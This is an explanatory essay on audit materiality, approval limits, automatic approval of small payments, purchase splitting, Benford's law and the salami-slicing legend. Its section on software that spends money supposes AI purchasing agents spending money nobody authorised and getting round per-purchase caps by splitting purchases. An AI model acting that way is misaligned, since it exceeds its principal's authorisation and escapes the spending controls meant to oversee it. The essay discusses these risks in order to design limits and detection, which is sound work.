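# Reasonable assurance, materiality and the losses that internal controls tolerate

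## What controls and audits promise, and what they do not

Internal control is the set of rules, approvals, records and checks that an organisation uses to keep its money and accounts in order. In a financial audit, outside accountants test those accounts each year and give an opinion on them. Both guard against error and fraud, but neither aims to stop every wrong payment. Each control costs money, so managers add only so many. Auditors look for material misstatements, meaning errors or frauds large enough to change the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. Some money can therefore leave an organisation wrongly without going through any check designed to catch it. The amount depends partly on how organisations divide the work of checking.

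A hypothetical company has revenue of $1 billion a year and pre-tax profit of $100 million. It makes 200,000 payments a year totalling $600 million, which is about 800 payments every working day at an average of $3,000 each. One wrong payment of average size equals 0.003% of the year's pre-tax profit.

### Who checks what

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Under its general auditing standard, *AS 1000* (2024), management is responsible for the financial statements and the auditor is responsible for expressing an opinion on them. Some audits also cover the controls behind the statements. In those audits, managers build, maintain and assess the controls, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether they work.

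The IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, also states that the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud rests with management and those who oversee it, usually a board of directors (*ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet*, 2025). The revised fraud standard, ISA 240, applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

Internal auditors, who are usually employees, test whether their organisation's own controls work. Traditionally they reported only to senior managers, which is a problem when a senior manager is the person getting round the controls. Williams (1981) said in *The Accounting Provisions of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, a speech published as chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that about a third of internal auditors by then reported directly to the board or to its audit committee, the group of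 directors who oversee the accounts. Internal auditors can pursue losses far too small to interest an external auditor, but they still have to choose where to look.

The external auditor's job is narrower than many people suppose. Auditors do not examine every transaction, and a clean audit report is an opinion, not a guarantee of accuracy (Brennan and Gray, 2005, *The Impact of Materiality*). Current standards do make auditors responsible for seeking misstatements large enough to be material, whether they come from error or fraud, so Brennan and Gray's claim that detecting fraud is not the function of an audit goes too far as a description of those standards. In 2022, staff of the SEC's chief accountant wrote in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that they had heard of too many auditors beginning any discussion of fraud with a list of what they do not have to do. The staff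 feared that this habit makes auditors less sceptical and fraud harder to find.

### Two meanings of reasonable assurance

Auditors and lawmakers both use "reasonable assurance" for the level of confidence they expect, but they mean slightly different things by it.

A PCAOB standard describes reasonable assurance in an audit as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". The auditor reaches it by reducing audit risk, the chance of approving accounts that contain a material misstatement, to an "appropriately low level". The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) breaks that risk into parts. Inherent risk is the susceptibility of an item in the accounts to misstatement before anyone considers the controls over it. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls will neither prevent a misstatement nor detect it in good time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests will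 miss it. The auditor can change only detection risk, and has to gather more evidence to lower it when the other two are high. Neither standard attaches a percentage to "high" or to "appropriately low".

Auditors do not offer certainty even about large misstatements, because of the nature of audit evidence and the characteristics of fraud, as the PCAOB's *AS 1001* explained before AS 1000 replaced it. They offer no assurance about small misstatements unless these add up to something material. Audit risk covers only misstatements that could be material, alone or in combination, so an auditor who reduced it to zero could still leave small ones in place. A footnote in the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) states that auditors need not plan or perform an audit to detect immaterial misstatements.

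US securities law sets a different test for the controls that management runs. Section 13(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, in the text that the Federal Reserve publishes, requires public companies to maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurances of four things:

- transactions follow management's general or specific authorisation;
- the records are good enough to prepare proper financial statements and to keep track of assets;
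- access to assets also follows management's authorisation;
- someone compares the recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals and acts on any difference.

Much of this list concerns the money and goods themselves, regardless of what the published accounts show. The section then defines reasonable assurances as the degree of assurance that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs".

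The requirement goes back to a bribery scandal. Brennan (1990) recounts in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Amendments of 1988* that about 435 corporations told the SEC between 1974 and 1976 that they had made improper or questionable payments to foreign officials or politicians. The SEC was most alarmed that some companies had falsified their own books, often without the knowledge of their boards or outside auditors. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which banned foreign bribery and set rules for records and controls. The President signed it on 19 December 1977, according to the Department of Justice's *Legislative History*.

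The Act's 1977 text used the term "reasonable assurances" without defining it, and businesses complained. Congress asked its audit agency, the General Accounting Office, for a study, and the GAO (1981) reported that many companies thought compliance cost more than it was worth. Many also wanted a materiality standard, under which the law would cover only amounts that matter to investors. An American Bar Association committee argued that the Act already contained one. Brennan reports that the GAO advised Congress against the idea because materiality measures what investors need to know, while the accounting rules were meant to prevent bribery.

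Williams had rejected a materiality standard in his January 1981 speech, some weeks before the GAO reported, and the SEC adopted the speech as formal policy the same month. At a large company, a payment might have to run into the millions to be material to the accounts. Controls that ignored everything smaller would be useless, and most of the slush funds and bribes that had prompted the Act were much smaller.

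Williams did not want perfection either, because of its cost: "Thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds." On this view, one measure of a reasonable system is whether the benefits of improving it would be significantly greater than the expense. Suppose that a second reviewer for small orders would cost the example company $60,000 a year and would stop $8,000 of wrong payments. A prudent manager would not hire the reviewer, and the law would allow the loss of $8,000 a year to continue. If the reviewer would stop $70,000, the post would pay for itself, but Williams's reasoning would not clearly require it, since the Act allows a range of reasonable judgments and companies need not adopt every control that is worth its cost. An organisation's residual loss is the loss that remains after it has put in place the controls it chooses to pay for.

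Williams qualified this in two ways. Managers may have to add up small losses that recur often and come from a common source, and treat the total as a significant problem. And although every system fails occasionally, the failures in an adequate one are isolated, and the company has a reasonable chance of promptly finding and correcting them. A manager who dismisses thousands of $40 losses one at a time, because each is too small to be worth pursuing, has not met that test.

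Congress added the "prudent officials" definition in amendments signed on 23 August 1988. The conference report explained that the standard did not demand unrealistic precision and that reasonableness involves weighing several factors, including the cost of compliance. It also warned that a pure cost-benefit test might weaken existing controls. Brennan thought the amendment created more confusion than it removed. The definition leaves open how prudent an official has to be. It resembles the standard that courts apply to trustees who manage other people's money, and might be stricter than the old standard.

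This criticism of the drafting seems fair, since the statute gives no dollar figure. But the definition helps with the dispute over materiality. The SEC's staff thinks reasonable assurance under section 13(b) depends on what would satisfy prudent officials, not on a materiality analysis. A company can therefore break the law over sums that its auditor has no duty to look for.

Checking at the example company thus has two lower limits. The external auditor's limit is materiality, which is likely to be in the millions of dollars for a business of this size. Management's limit is the point at which another control costs more than it saves, which is far lower but still well above zero. For anything between the two, the company depends on its own controls and its internal auditors. Nobody has undertaken to look for anything smaller, so it is discovered only by luck or because someone speaks up.

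### A loss is not a misstatement

A second gap can arise whatever the size of the loss. Auditors look for misstatements, which are differences between the figures or descriptions in the accounts and those that the accounting rules require. A loss is money or goods that the organisation no longer has and for which it received nothing. A theft can cause a loss while producing hardly any misstatement.

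Suppose that an employee of the example company submits a $40,000 invoice from a consulting firm that does not exist. Bookkeepers record every transaction twice, as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. If nobody spots the fraud, they make these two entries:

| Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives | Consulting expense $40,000 | Accounts payable $40,000 |
| The company pays it | Accounts payable $40,000 | Cash $40,000 |

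The two entries in accounts payable, the record of what the company owes its suppliers, cancel out. Cash is $40,000 lower and expenses are $40,000 higher, so profit is $40,000 lower. Had the bookkeepers known the truth, they would have recorded this instead:

| Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the money | Loss from theft $40,000 | Cash $40,000 |

Profit is the same in both versions. The accounts show the $40,000 loss, but under the wrong label. (Correct accounts might also include a claim against the thief or an insurer, if recovery were likely enough.) An auditor checking only the profit figure would have nothing to correct, even if there were twenty-five such invoices totalling $1 million. In principle the same is true of much larger sums, although at some point the false label and the failure to mention the theft would themselves mislead a reader.

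The effect on the accounts depends on where the false entry is recorded. If the thief describes the purchase as equipment, the company records an asset that does not exist. With a five-year life, it would charge $8,000 of the cost against profit each year, so first-year profit would be $32,000 too high. Writing off the rest over the next four years would remove the error from the balance sheet, but the money would still be missing. Stealing goods from a warehouse creates no entry, so profit stays too high until somebody counts the stock and writes off the shortfall. That count is an example of the fourth objective in section 13(b), comparing records with real assets. It allows the company to correct its accounts even if nobody learns who took the goods.

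False reporting can mislead investors without any money leaving the company. If managers invent a $5 million sale, they debit accounts receivable, the record of what customers owe, and credit revenue. Reported pre-tax profit rises from $100 million to $105 million, and investors who rely on that figure may pay too much for the shares.

| What happened | Company's direct loss | Error in first-year pre-tax profit |
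|---|---|---|
| False invoice recorded as consulting expense | $40,000 | None |
| Same invoice recorded as equipment with a five-year life | $40,000 | $32,000 too high |
| Theft of stock, before a count | $40,000 | $40,000 too high |
| Invented sale | None | $5,000,000 too high |

SEC staff classify theft of this kind as asset misappropriation and the invented sale as financial reporting misconduct. An audit of the accounts is much better suited to detecting the invented sale. It can also uncover the theft, for instance when an auditor happens to pick the consulting invoice and asks for evidence of the work, but the size of the theft is a poor guide to whether it will distort the figures being audited.

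The false invoice is still unlawful. Section 13(b) also forbids anyone to knowingly falsify a company's books or circumvent its controls, whatever the amount, and auditors may have to treat even a small deliberate misstatement as serious. Williams saw no need for action against the company itself if a junior employee committed the violation without top management's knowledge, the controls were adequate, and the company corrected the problem.

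### Software that spends money

A delegated system is software, such as an AI agent, that may commit an organisation's money within set limits. Misdirected funds are money that such a system spends, by mistake or by design, on something its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) did not authorise. If a purchasing agent with a $5,000 limit spends $3,000 on computing that nobody wanted, the books show an expense and a fall in cash, as with the false consulting invoice, and the profit figure is correct. The payment is within the limit, but management did not authorise it.

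Williams blamed human nature for the failures that no control system can prevent, citing a careless bookkeeper, an overzealous agent and an unscrupulous employee. Software can repeat one fault, or pursue one aim, across thousands of payments that each look like an isolated slip. COSO publishes a widely used control framework, and its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the framework's 17 existing principles to AI instead of proposing a separate set. It covers uses such as automated transaction processing and autonomous task execution, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026). The old principles may well be adequate, but the cost calculation is harder because managers who decide which small losses to tolerate have mostly learned from losses caused by people working at human speed.

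## Approval limits and automatic approval of small payments

Managers who accept some small losses have to tell their staff which payments to check. Most do this with approval limits, which are the amounts up to which a person or system may commit the organisation's money without further approval. A payment above the limit needs a more senior signature, while one far below it may go out without anyone reviewing it.

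### From request to reconciliation

Suppose an engineer at the example company requests a $3,000 pump. The engineer's manager can approve it only if $3,000 is within the manager's limit. Ramp, a company that sells payment cards and expense software to businesses, describes a common arrangement in which managers approve expenses under $500 and directors approve those from $500 to $2,500. Under those limits, the pump would need approval from someone above a director.

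After approval, the purchasing department sends the supplier a purchase order stating the item, the quantity and the price. The warehouse records the pump's arrival, and the supplier sends an invoice. The accounts payable staff then compare the order, the record of receipt and the invoice, and pay the supplier if all three agree. Accountants call this comparison a three-way match. A two-way match leaves out one of the three documents. Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* requires a three-way match for goods that pass through the university's receiving departments, and Virginia Tech does the same comparison before it pays. Later, somebody reconciles the accounts by comparing the bank or card statement with the company's own records and looking into any difference.

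These checks cannot replace one another. The approver decides whether the company should buy a pump, and the match shows whether the right pump arrived at the agreed price. Reconciliation would catch a payment that nobody recorded, but not one that a manager should not have approved, because the bank statement and the books would show the same amount.

### Steps that small payments skip

Some universities allow small bills to be paid unless the department objects. Under Michigan Tech's *Purchase Orders*, accounts payable automatically pays orders of less than $1,000, and a department that objects has to get in touch as soon as possible. At $1,000 or more, the department must approve the invoice first. MSU-Northern's *804.20 Rapid Invoice Processing* (2007, revised 2023) also lets staff pay invoices under $1,000 on receipt unless a department has told them otherwise.

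Other universities drop different steps. Dartmouth's undated guidance does not require anyone to record the arrival of an order under $2,500, so accounts payable will pay an invoice that matches the order even if the goods never came. The University of Wyoming's *Non-PO Invoice Processing* allows some invoices under $5,000 without a purchase order but still sends them to an approver, who has no agreed price to compare with the bill.

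Organisations can also let small differences between documents through unexamined, up to a limit called a matching tolerance. The software company Infor's *Match tolerances* points out that without a tolerance, a person would have to deal with every transaction that does not match exactly. Microsoft's *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation* describes tolerances set as a percentage or as an amount.

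Virginia Tech's *Procedure 20310f* (2023) lets accounts payable pay up to $100 more than the order on each line of an invoice. At Oregon State University (2021), an invoice line may need further approval if it exceeds the order by 10% or $250, whichever is less. Shipping has a separate $50 allowance.

| Price of the line on the order | Largest overcharge within tolerance at Virginia Tech | Largest overcharge within tolerance at Oregon State University |
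|---|---|---|
| $20 | $100 | $2 |
| $400 | $100 | $40 |
| $10,000 | $100 | $250 |

A flat tolerance is large relative to the price of cheap items, so Virginia Tech could pay $120 for something it ordered at $20. The department can ask the supplier for a credit afterwards if it notices the overcharge. Because the tolerance applies to each line, an invoice with ten lines could exceed the order by $1,000 without further approval.

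With company cards, the employee pays first and someone checks the purchase later. Clemson University's *Negative Assurance of a Receipt* (2010) accepts a signed monthly statement as the match for card purchases. *Purchasing Methods*, a guide from SPS Finance at another university, allows cards for items under $2,500 but not for services.

Employees' expense claims get similar treatment. Duke University's *GAP 200.034, Expense Reports* lets each business unit set its own dollar thresholds for approval. On the SAP Concur Community, a forum for users of the expense system, one administrator wrote that 20–22% of claims stop in the administrator's office, while simple, low-value claims that break no rule go through automatically. The office audits a small sample of the automatic approvals to check that the rules are right. Carnegie Mellon University's *Employee Reimbursement Audit Approach* also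 relies on checks after payment. Each month, auditors select a sample of paid claims according to risk and look for problems such as missing receipts and weak business reasons.

Some expense claims may have no receipt to check. Under the US Internal Revenue Service's *Publication 463, Travel, Gift, and Car Expenses*, a business generally needs no receipt for an expense under $75, unless it is for lodging. The rule covers only certain categories of expense, and for a meal someone must still record who was there and what business they discussed, according to the Miami Herald. Shoeboxed, a receipt-scanning company, found that 57% of the receipts its customers send are under $75. Employers can still require receipts, but one that follows the tax rule will have little evidence of a $60 taxi ride beyond the employee's word.

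### The federal micro-purchase threshold

US federal buyers can make much larger purchases without asking for competing quotes, up to a limit called the micro-purchase threshold, provided that they consider the price reasonable. *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a final rule in the Federal Register, raised the threshold from $10,000 to $15,000 on 1 October 2025, and the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* lists no later change. Lower limits apply to some construction ($2,000) and some services ($2,500). In certain emergencies the limit is $25,000 inside the United States and $40,000 outside it.

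In fiscal years 2022 to 2024, agencies made an average of about 562,000 awards a year of $10,000 or less. The Federal Register notice estimates that about 49,000 more fell between the old limit and the new one, so the new limit covers about 9% more awards.

*13.203 Purchase guidelines*, a section of the federal purchasing rules, limits price checks on small purchases because the cost of verifying a price "may more than offset potential savings from detecting instances of overpricing". Buyers need to verify a price only if they have reason to doubt it, such as a lower price last time, or if they have no comparable price to judge it by.

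The government is now rewriting these rules. Its model text, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the same reasoning about cost and encourages agency heads to delegate the authority to make micro-purchases. It also makes the government purchase card one of two main ways to pay for them. Petty cash has a much lower limit, normally $500 a transaction. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that virtually all agencies had adopted the model texts before the government formally proposed this part of the rewrite on 18 September 2026.

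### When a review pays for itself

The federal argument can be put as a formula. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, *A* the amount the organisation would lose, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the problem in time to stop the payment or recover the money, and *c* the cost of the review. Over many similar payments, each review saves *p* × *A* × *d* on average. Reviewing them is worthwhile if

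*p* × *A* × *d* > *c*

If a $150 payment has a 2% chance of being wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of problems, the expected saving from a review is 0.02 × $150 × 0.8 = $2.40. A review that costs $10 therefore loses $7.60 on average. The smallest payment worth reviewing is *c* / (*p* × *d*), where *c* is the cost of the review, *p* is the chance that the payment is wrong, and *d* is the share of problems the reviewer catches. Here that is $10 / 0.016, or $625, which is in the same range as the $1,000 limits at Michigan Tech and MSU-Northern.

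Suppose that 120,000 of the example company's 200,000 yearly payments are under $500 and average $150. They make up 60% of the payments but, at $18 million, only 3% of the money. The other 80,000 payments total $582 million. The next table assumes that reviewers catch every wrong payment.

| Payments reviewed | Cost of each review | Total cost | Share of the value that must be wrong to break even |
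|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 under $500 | $10 | $1,200,000 | 6.7% |
| 80,000 of $500 or more | $10 | $800,000 | 0.14% |
| 120,000 under $500 | $0.05 | $6,000 | 0.03% |

If reviewers caught only half of the problems, each percentage in the last column would double. Even at 6.7%, one dollar in fifteen of the small payments would have to be wrong before reviewing them all was worth the cost. That would be a very poor record, so a prudent manager would probably not pay for a full review. The $18 million is the total value of the lightly checked payments, not an estimate of the loss.

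The $10 figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Ramp estimates that processing a $5 coffee expense takes 14 minutes of labour and costs a company over $20: four minutes for the employee to deal with the receipt, three for a manager's question, and seven for a finance associate to check and record the claim. Ramp sells software meant to replace this work, and the company would have to record the expense even if nobody reviewed it, so the review alone costs less than $20. It probably still costs more than the coffee, in which case reviewing such claims would lose money even if every one were false.

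The formula also counts each payment separately, which can understate the value of reviews. If a reviewer finds a $150 monthly subscription that nobody uses, cancelling it saves $1,800 over a year, so the break-even chance of error for that review falls from 6.7% to about 0.6%.

Reviews also deter bad claims. Employees who learn that nobody reads claims under $500 may start to submit more bad ones, so the error rate measured while they expected a check could understate the later rate. Reviewing a random sample is a reasonable compromise. Checking 5% of the small payments would take 6,000 reviews and cost $60,000, and it would give managers an estimate of *p*, which they would otherwise have to guess.

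### Software as the reviewer

Cheap automated review can make smaller payments worth checking, and companies have begun to buy it. PYMNTS's *Ramp Debuts AI Agents Designed for Company Controllers* reports that in July 2025 Ramp released AI agents that enforce expense policies. Less than six months after launch, more than 1,000 finance teams were using Ramp's agent for a first review of expenses, according to Ramp's *How 1,000+ teams automated expense reviews*.

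Ramp's Policy Agent compares each expense with the company's written policy, the receipt and details of the purchase, then recommends approval, rejection or review by a person. *Use Policy Agent for approvals* explains that a business can also let the agent approve expenses that clearly comply, for instance those under $1,000 or from particular merchants. Automatic approval may already be on for new businesses that keep Ramp's default settings. Human reviewers can override the agent only on expenses they look at.

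Ramp reports that people need to examine only 10–15% of transactions. If that share held for the example company's small payments, staff would still review 12,000 to 18,000 of them, at a cost of $120,000 to $180,000. The software would add $6,000, for a total of $126,000 to $186,000, and the review would break even if 0.7% to 1.0% of the payments' value were wrong. That is far below 6.7%, but most of the cost is still human labour, so the 5-cent figure on its own is misleading.

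Ramp's launch announcement also gave the agents' accuracy as 99%, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many expenses break the rules. If 1% did, software that approved everything would be 99% accurate and catch nothing. The more useful figure is *d*, the share of bad payments that the software stops. Ramp reported at launch that its agents caught 15 times as much out-of-policy spending as non-AI alternatives, and its later article gave the figure as seven times. Neither multiple gives *d*, because software that catches many times more than a poor reviewer can still miss much of the bad spending.

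### Spending limits for AI agents

AI agents can also make purchases, using cards from the payment company Stripe. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* shows how a business can limit how much an agent spends, where and how often. Its sample settings allow $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month. Another sample restricts an AI travel agent's card to airlines and hotels, and a business can issue a card that stops working after one use.

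The business can have its own software approve or decline each purchase as the agent attempts it. That software might check whether the seller fits the task, or whether the agent has made an unusual number of attempts in a short time. By default, it has two seconds to respond. If it takes longer, Stripe applies the card's default rules, so the fixed limits still matter if the live check fails.

Ramp's *Limits & restrictions* describes cards that agents can use for one-time purchases. The cards do not work for subscriptions, recurring bills or metered AI services, or at 13 categories of merchant, including betting businesses and securities brokers. Stripe's travel example is stricter because it allows only two categories of merchant. Both methods control only the type of seller, so an agent whose card works only at airlines and hotels could still book an unnecessary flight.

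A cap on each purchase does not limit total spending. An agent with a $100 cap that makes 50 purchases a day can spend $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year, and it can get around the cap by splitting a larger purchase. Only a cap on spending over a period, usually called a budget, limits the total. Meow, which offers cards with such caps, makes the same distinction in *Spend Controls for AI Agents* between a per-transaction cap, which limits a single mistake, and a daily cap, which limits the damage over time. It gives the example of an agent limited to $200 per transaction and $2,000 a month.

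| Limits on one card | Most it can spend in one purchase | Most it can spend in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe's sample for agents: $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month | $100 | $12,000 |
| Meow's example: $200 per purchase and $2,000 a month | $200 | $24,000 |
| Stripe's default if a business sets no limit: $500 a day | $500 | $182,500 |
| A $100 cap per purchase and no budget | $100 | Depends on the number of purchases |

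The default in the third row comes from Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*. As Stripe words it, the $500 daily limit applies only if a business has set no spending limits of its own. A business that adds only a $100 cap per purchase would therefore seem to lose the daily limit, and might increase the total it can spend on the card.

Spending can also slightly exceed a budget, because Stripe can take up to 30 seconds to add new spending to the running total, and tips and fees that arrive later can push a card over its limit. These overruns are probably minor for a person with a card but could matter more for software that makes many purchases within seconds.

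It also matters who can change the limits. Fireblocks, which provides systems for holding and paying with digital currency, enforces its caps on its own systems instead of in the agent's code. It also warns that a balance check is not a spending limit, since a well-funded account will pay whatever the merchant asks unless a rule prevents it. Stripe suggests having agents scan card transactions for unusual spending. That could work well, but a business would be unwise to give the job to the agent that made the purchases.

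Limits on individual cards do not control the number of cards. Fifty agents with $1,000 a month each can spend $600,000 a year without any of them going over budget. A Stripe customer can set one limit across all of a cardholder's cards, which helps if an agent has several. But Meow's *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026) describes cards that agents issue themselves, and Stripe lets some customers ask an agent to create both cards and cardholders. A limit on existing cardholders would not cover a new one, so a business that gives an agent this permission also needs a cap on the account that funds all the cards.

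## Splitting payments below a limit, and the salami-slicing legend

A limit on each payment gives little protection if a buyer can divide one purchase into several. Suppose an employee of the example company may spend up to $500 without approval and wants 16 chairs at $60 each. One order would cost $960 and need a manager's approval, but the employee could avoid this by placing two orders of eight chairs at $480 each.

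Auditors call this purchase splitting. US federal purchasing rules forbid cardholders to divide a single purchase to stay under their agency's limit or the micro-purchase threshold, according to the law firm Jackson Kelly's *GSA Releases Audit Report of its Purchase Card Program*. Whether orders count as split depends on what the buyer needed at the time. If the department needed eight chairs on Monday and hired eight more people on Thursday, the same two orders would be legitimate.

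Splitting an order is not necessarily theft. The company still gets its chairs, perhaps at a fair price, but the purchase avoids the approval or competing quotes that a single larger order would have required.

The timing of orders can make the intention to split a purchase fairly plain. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, describes a cardholder at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) who bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900 and, 22 minutes later, bought 16 more from the same vendor at the same price. Another cardholder divided an order for three copier rentals into three transactions within four minutes.

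### How often auditors find it

Audits give very different impressions of how common splitting is, largely because auditors choose transactions differently. The US Department of Agriculture's inspector general (USDA OIG, 2024) sampled 200 of 428,645 card transactions worth between $100 and $10,000. Four of them (2%) belonged to split-purchase patterns, each involving a different cardholder. If this was a simple random sample, the true share is probably between about 0.5% and 5%, or roughly 2,000 to 22,000 transactions. Missing paperwork was much more common, affecting 71 of the 200.

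The VA's inspector general searched the card records by computer, comparing details such as the date, merchant, card number and amount. FEDweek reports that the search found about 226,000 potential split purchases worth more than $560 million, or roughly $2,500 each. These are candidates for investigation, so the figures don't measure losses or even confirmed violations.

Local auditors also suspect more split payments than they prove. Prince George's County Council's *Performance Audit Office of Procurement Purchasing Card Program* (2025) lists 123 possible splits in one fiscal year, and the auditors reviewed 13 of them. The Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) confirms that cardholders split several transactions to get round a limit, but it does not estimate a rate.

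A third approach is to pick the transactions that look riskiest. NARA OIG (2025), the inspector general's office at the US National Archives, tested 49 high-risk transactions out of 11,153. This is a sensible way to find problems with limited staff, but the failure rate among the 49 would be a poor guide to the rate among the other 11,104.

*Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), used a statistical sample to test controls and data mining, a computer search for suspicious patterns, to find cases of abuse. GAO's later *Government Purchase Cards* found little evidence of potential fraud in small purchases, although 22% of the sampled transactions lacked complete documentation. Missing records matter because an auditor often needs the original request to tell one divided purchase from two separate ones.

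### Supplier totals and clusters below the limit

The most direct test adds up payments to each supplier over a period and flags any group in which every payment is below the limit but the total is above it. Three payments of $480 to a furniture supplier, on a Monday, that Wednesday and the following Tuesday, would pass a test that covers one day at a time. A seven-day window would catch the first two, which total $960, and a 30-day window would catch all three.

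Longer windows also produce more false alarms. A canteen that spends $130 a week on bread passes $500 in four weeks without splitting anything. Adding up payments by card misses an order that two colleagues have split between their cards, while adding them up by supplier across the whole company flags departments that happen to use the same shop. It is probably best to run both checks and look first at payments close together in time.

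Auditors can also test for an unusual number of payments just under a limit. If the limit is $500, they might compare the number of payments from $400 to $449 with the number from $450 to $499. Large payments are usually rarer than small ones, so the higher range should contain slightly fewer. If it contains 300 and the lower range contains 200, they should find out why.

Payments may cluster just below a limit for innocent reasons. Suppliers like prices such as $495, and an employee may choose a cheaper model to avoid asking for approval, which limits are partly meant to encourage. Raising the limit from $500 to $750 helps to separate the explanations, because a cluster caused by a supplier's price should stay at $495, while one caused by splitting should move towards $750.

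### Benford's law

A broader test uses only the first digit of each amount. In many large collections of financial figures, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law, named after the physicist Frank Benford, gives the expected share for each first digit *d* from 1 to 9:

*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

For the digit 4, this is log₁₀(1.25), or about 9.7%. A price that rises by the same percentage every year illustrates the pattern. It has to double to get from $100 to $200, but needs only an 11% increase to get from $900 to $1,000, so it spends much longer with a first digit of 1 than with a first digit of 9.

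Suppose that staff at the example company make 972 purchases that follow the law, except that they halve 28 orders of between $800 and $998 to stay under the $500 limit. The company now has 1,000 payments:

| First digit | Share under Benford's law | Expected payments | Actual payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 301 | 293 |
| 2 | 17.6% | 176 | 171 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 125 | 121 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 97 | 150 |
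| 5 | 7.9% | 79 | 77 |
| 6 | 6.7% | 67 | 65 |
| 7 | 5.8% | 58 | 56 |
| 8 | 5.1% | 51 | 35 |
| 9 | 4.6% | 46 | 32 |

Chance alone would usually produce about 79 to 115 payments beginning with 4, so 150 is well outside the normal range. The shortage of 8s and 9s fits the same explanation, because halving a $960 order removes a 9 and adds two 4s.

The test would miss splitting on a small scale. Three halved orders would add only six 4s, which nobody could tell from chance. The test also treats $4.80, $48 and $480 alike. Auditors can narrow the search by putting the first two digits into the same formula. About nine in 1,000 amounts should begin with 48, so forty in 1,000 would stand out.

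Honest payments often depart from Benford's law too. Sixty phone contracts at $45 a month add sixty first-digit 4s each month. A card with a $500 cap can't be used for payments between $500 and $999, so its records will have too few of the higher first digits even if every buyer is honest. The law works best on amounts that range from a few dollars to many thousands, and works badly on fixed fees and other amounts with a narrow range. Software can run all three tests on every payment, but a person still has to ask the buyer what the money was for.

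### The programmer and the fractions of a cent

Purchase splitting takes several payments from one organisation, whereas in a much more famous scheme a thief takes a tiny amount from each of thousands of people. Security writers call this salami slicing. In the usual story, a bank calculates interest to several decimal places but pays it in whole cents, and a programmer sends the leftover fractions to a private account, which grows without any customer noticing. Snopes' *The Salami Technique* lists three films with a version of the plot: *Superman III*, *Hackers* and *Office Space*.

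The story is older than any of them. *Computer programmer steals insignificant interest on savings?* (Churchill, 1993) started an online discussion in which contributors remembered hearing it in the 1960s. One had heard it about an Air Force accounting office in Denver. Another recalled a magazine report from the late 1950s or early 1960s, but nobody produced the report.

Printed accounts start later. In *The first salami attack?* (2007), the security blog Shostack + Friends asked for the first documented case, and the earliest source a reader offered was Thomas Whiteside's *Computer Capers* (1978), most of which had first appeared in the *New Yorker*. A contributor to the 1993 discussion had checked Whiteside's sources and found two 1976 publications by Donn Parker, a computer crime researcher. At SRI International, a research institute, Parker then directed a 1979 manual for prosecutors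 that explains the rounding fraud with worked tables.

The main printed versions therefore trace back to Parker, who had no proven case. The 1989 edition of the manual, available from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, repeats the tables but adds that "no proven cases have ever been reported". It says the fraud is often discussed and helps to explain the general method.

Spencer (1991), in *Here's a challenge for floating point lovers*, was more dismissive, calling the story an apparent urban legend and pointing out that banks had watched their partial pennies since long before computers. According to the manual, experienced auditors also said that they had known the trick before computers and that a good auditor looks for it. John, in *salami slicing*, shows that people were still telling the story, and others still correcting them, in January 2026.

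Someone may have skimmed fractions of a cent from bank interest without it becoming public, since banks dislike publicising thefts by their own staff. In a *Reader's Digest* article, Strother describes an accountant, Eldon Royce, who began altering an employer's cost and income figures by fractions of a cent in 1963. Royce took more than $1 million in six years before he caused the scheme to be exposed. This is close to the legend, but the victim was one company and the fractions did not come from bank interest. Boing Boing's *Software programmer arrested for using the old "Superman III/Office Space" trick* covers an arrest that commenters connected with the online retailer Zulily.

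### What the rounding would be worth

In the manual's example, interest of 2.6% brings a balance of $15.86 to $16.27236. The bank records $16.27 and has $0.00236 left over. On the next account, $425.34 becomes $436.39884, which the bank rounds up to $436.40, so it is $0.00116 short. A legitimate program carries these remainders forward from account to account and occasionally gives a customer a cent more or less to keep the total right. The fraudulent program gives the positive remainders to its author and leaves the other customers to absorb the shortages.

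On 18 accounts this yields about three cents. The manual scales that up to 180,000 accounts and gets $300 each time the program runs.

The thief's yearly take is *N* × *n* × *f*, where *N* is the number of accounts, *n* is how many times a year the bank rounds them, and *f* is the average amount the thief keeps from each account each time. If the remainders are spread evenly, *f* is 0.125 cents for a thief who takes only the positive ones and 0.5 cents for a thief who rounds every balance down and keeps the whole fraction. The manual's figure for taking only positive remainders is higher than 0.125 cents because 18 accounts are a small sample.

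| Accounts | How often the bank rounds | Yearly yield at 0.125 cents | Yearly yield at 0.5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | Monthly | $2,700 | $10,800 |
| 1,000,000 | Monthly | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Daily | $456,250 | $1,825,000 |

The result depends heavily on how often the bank rounds and not at all on the size of the balances. The last row applies only to a bank that rounds each balance to a whole cent every day. A bank that keeps the fractions until the end of the month belongs in the row above.

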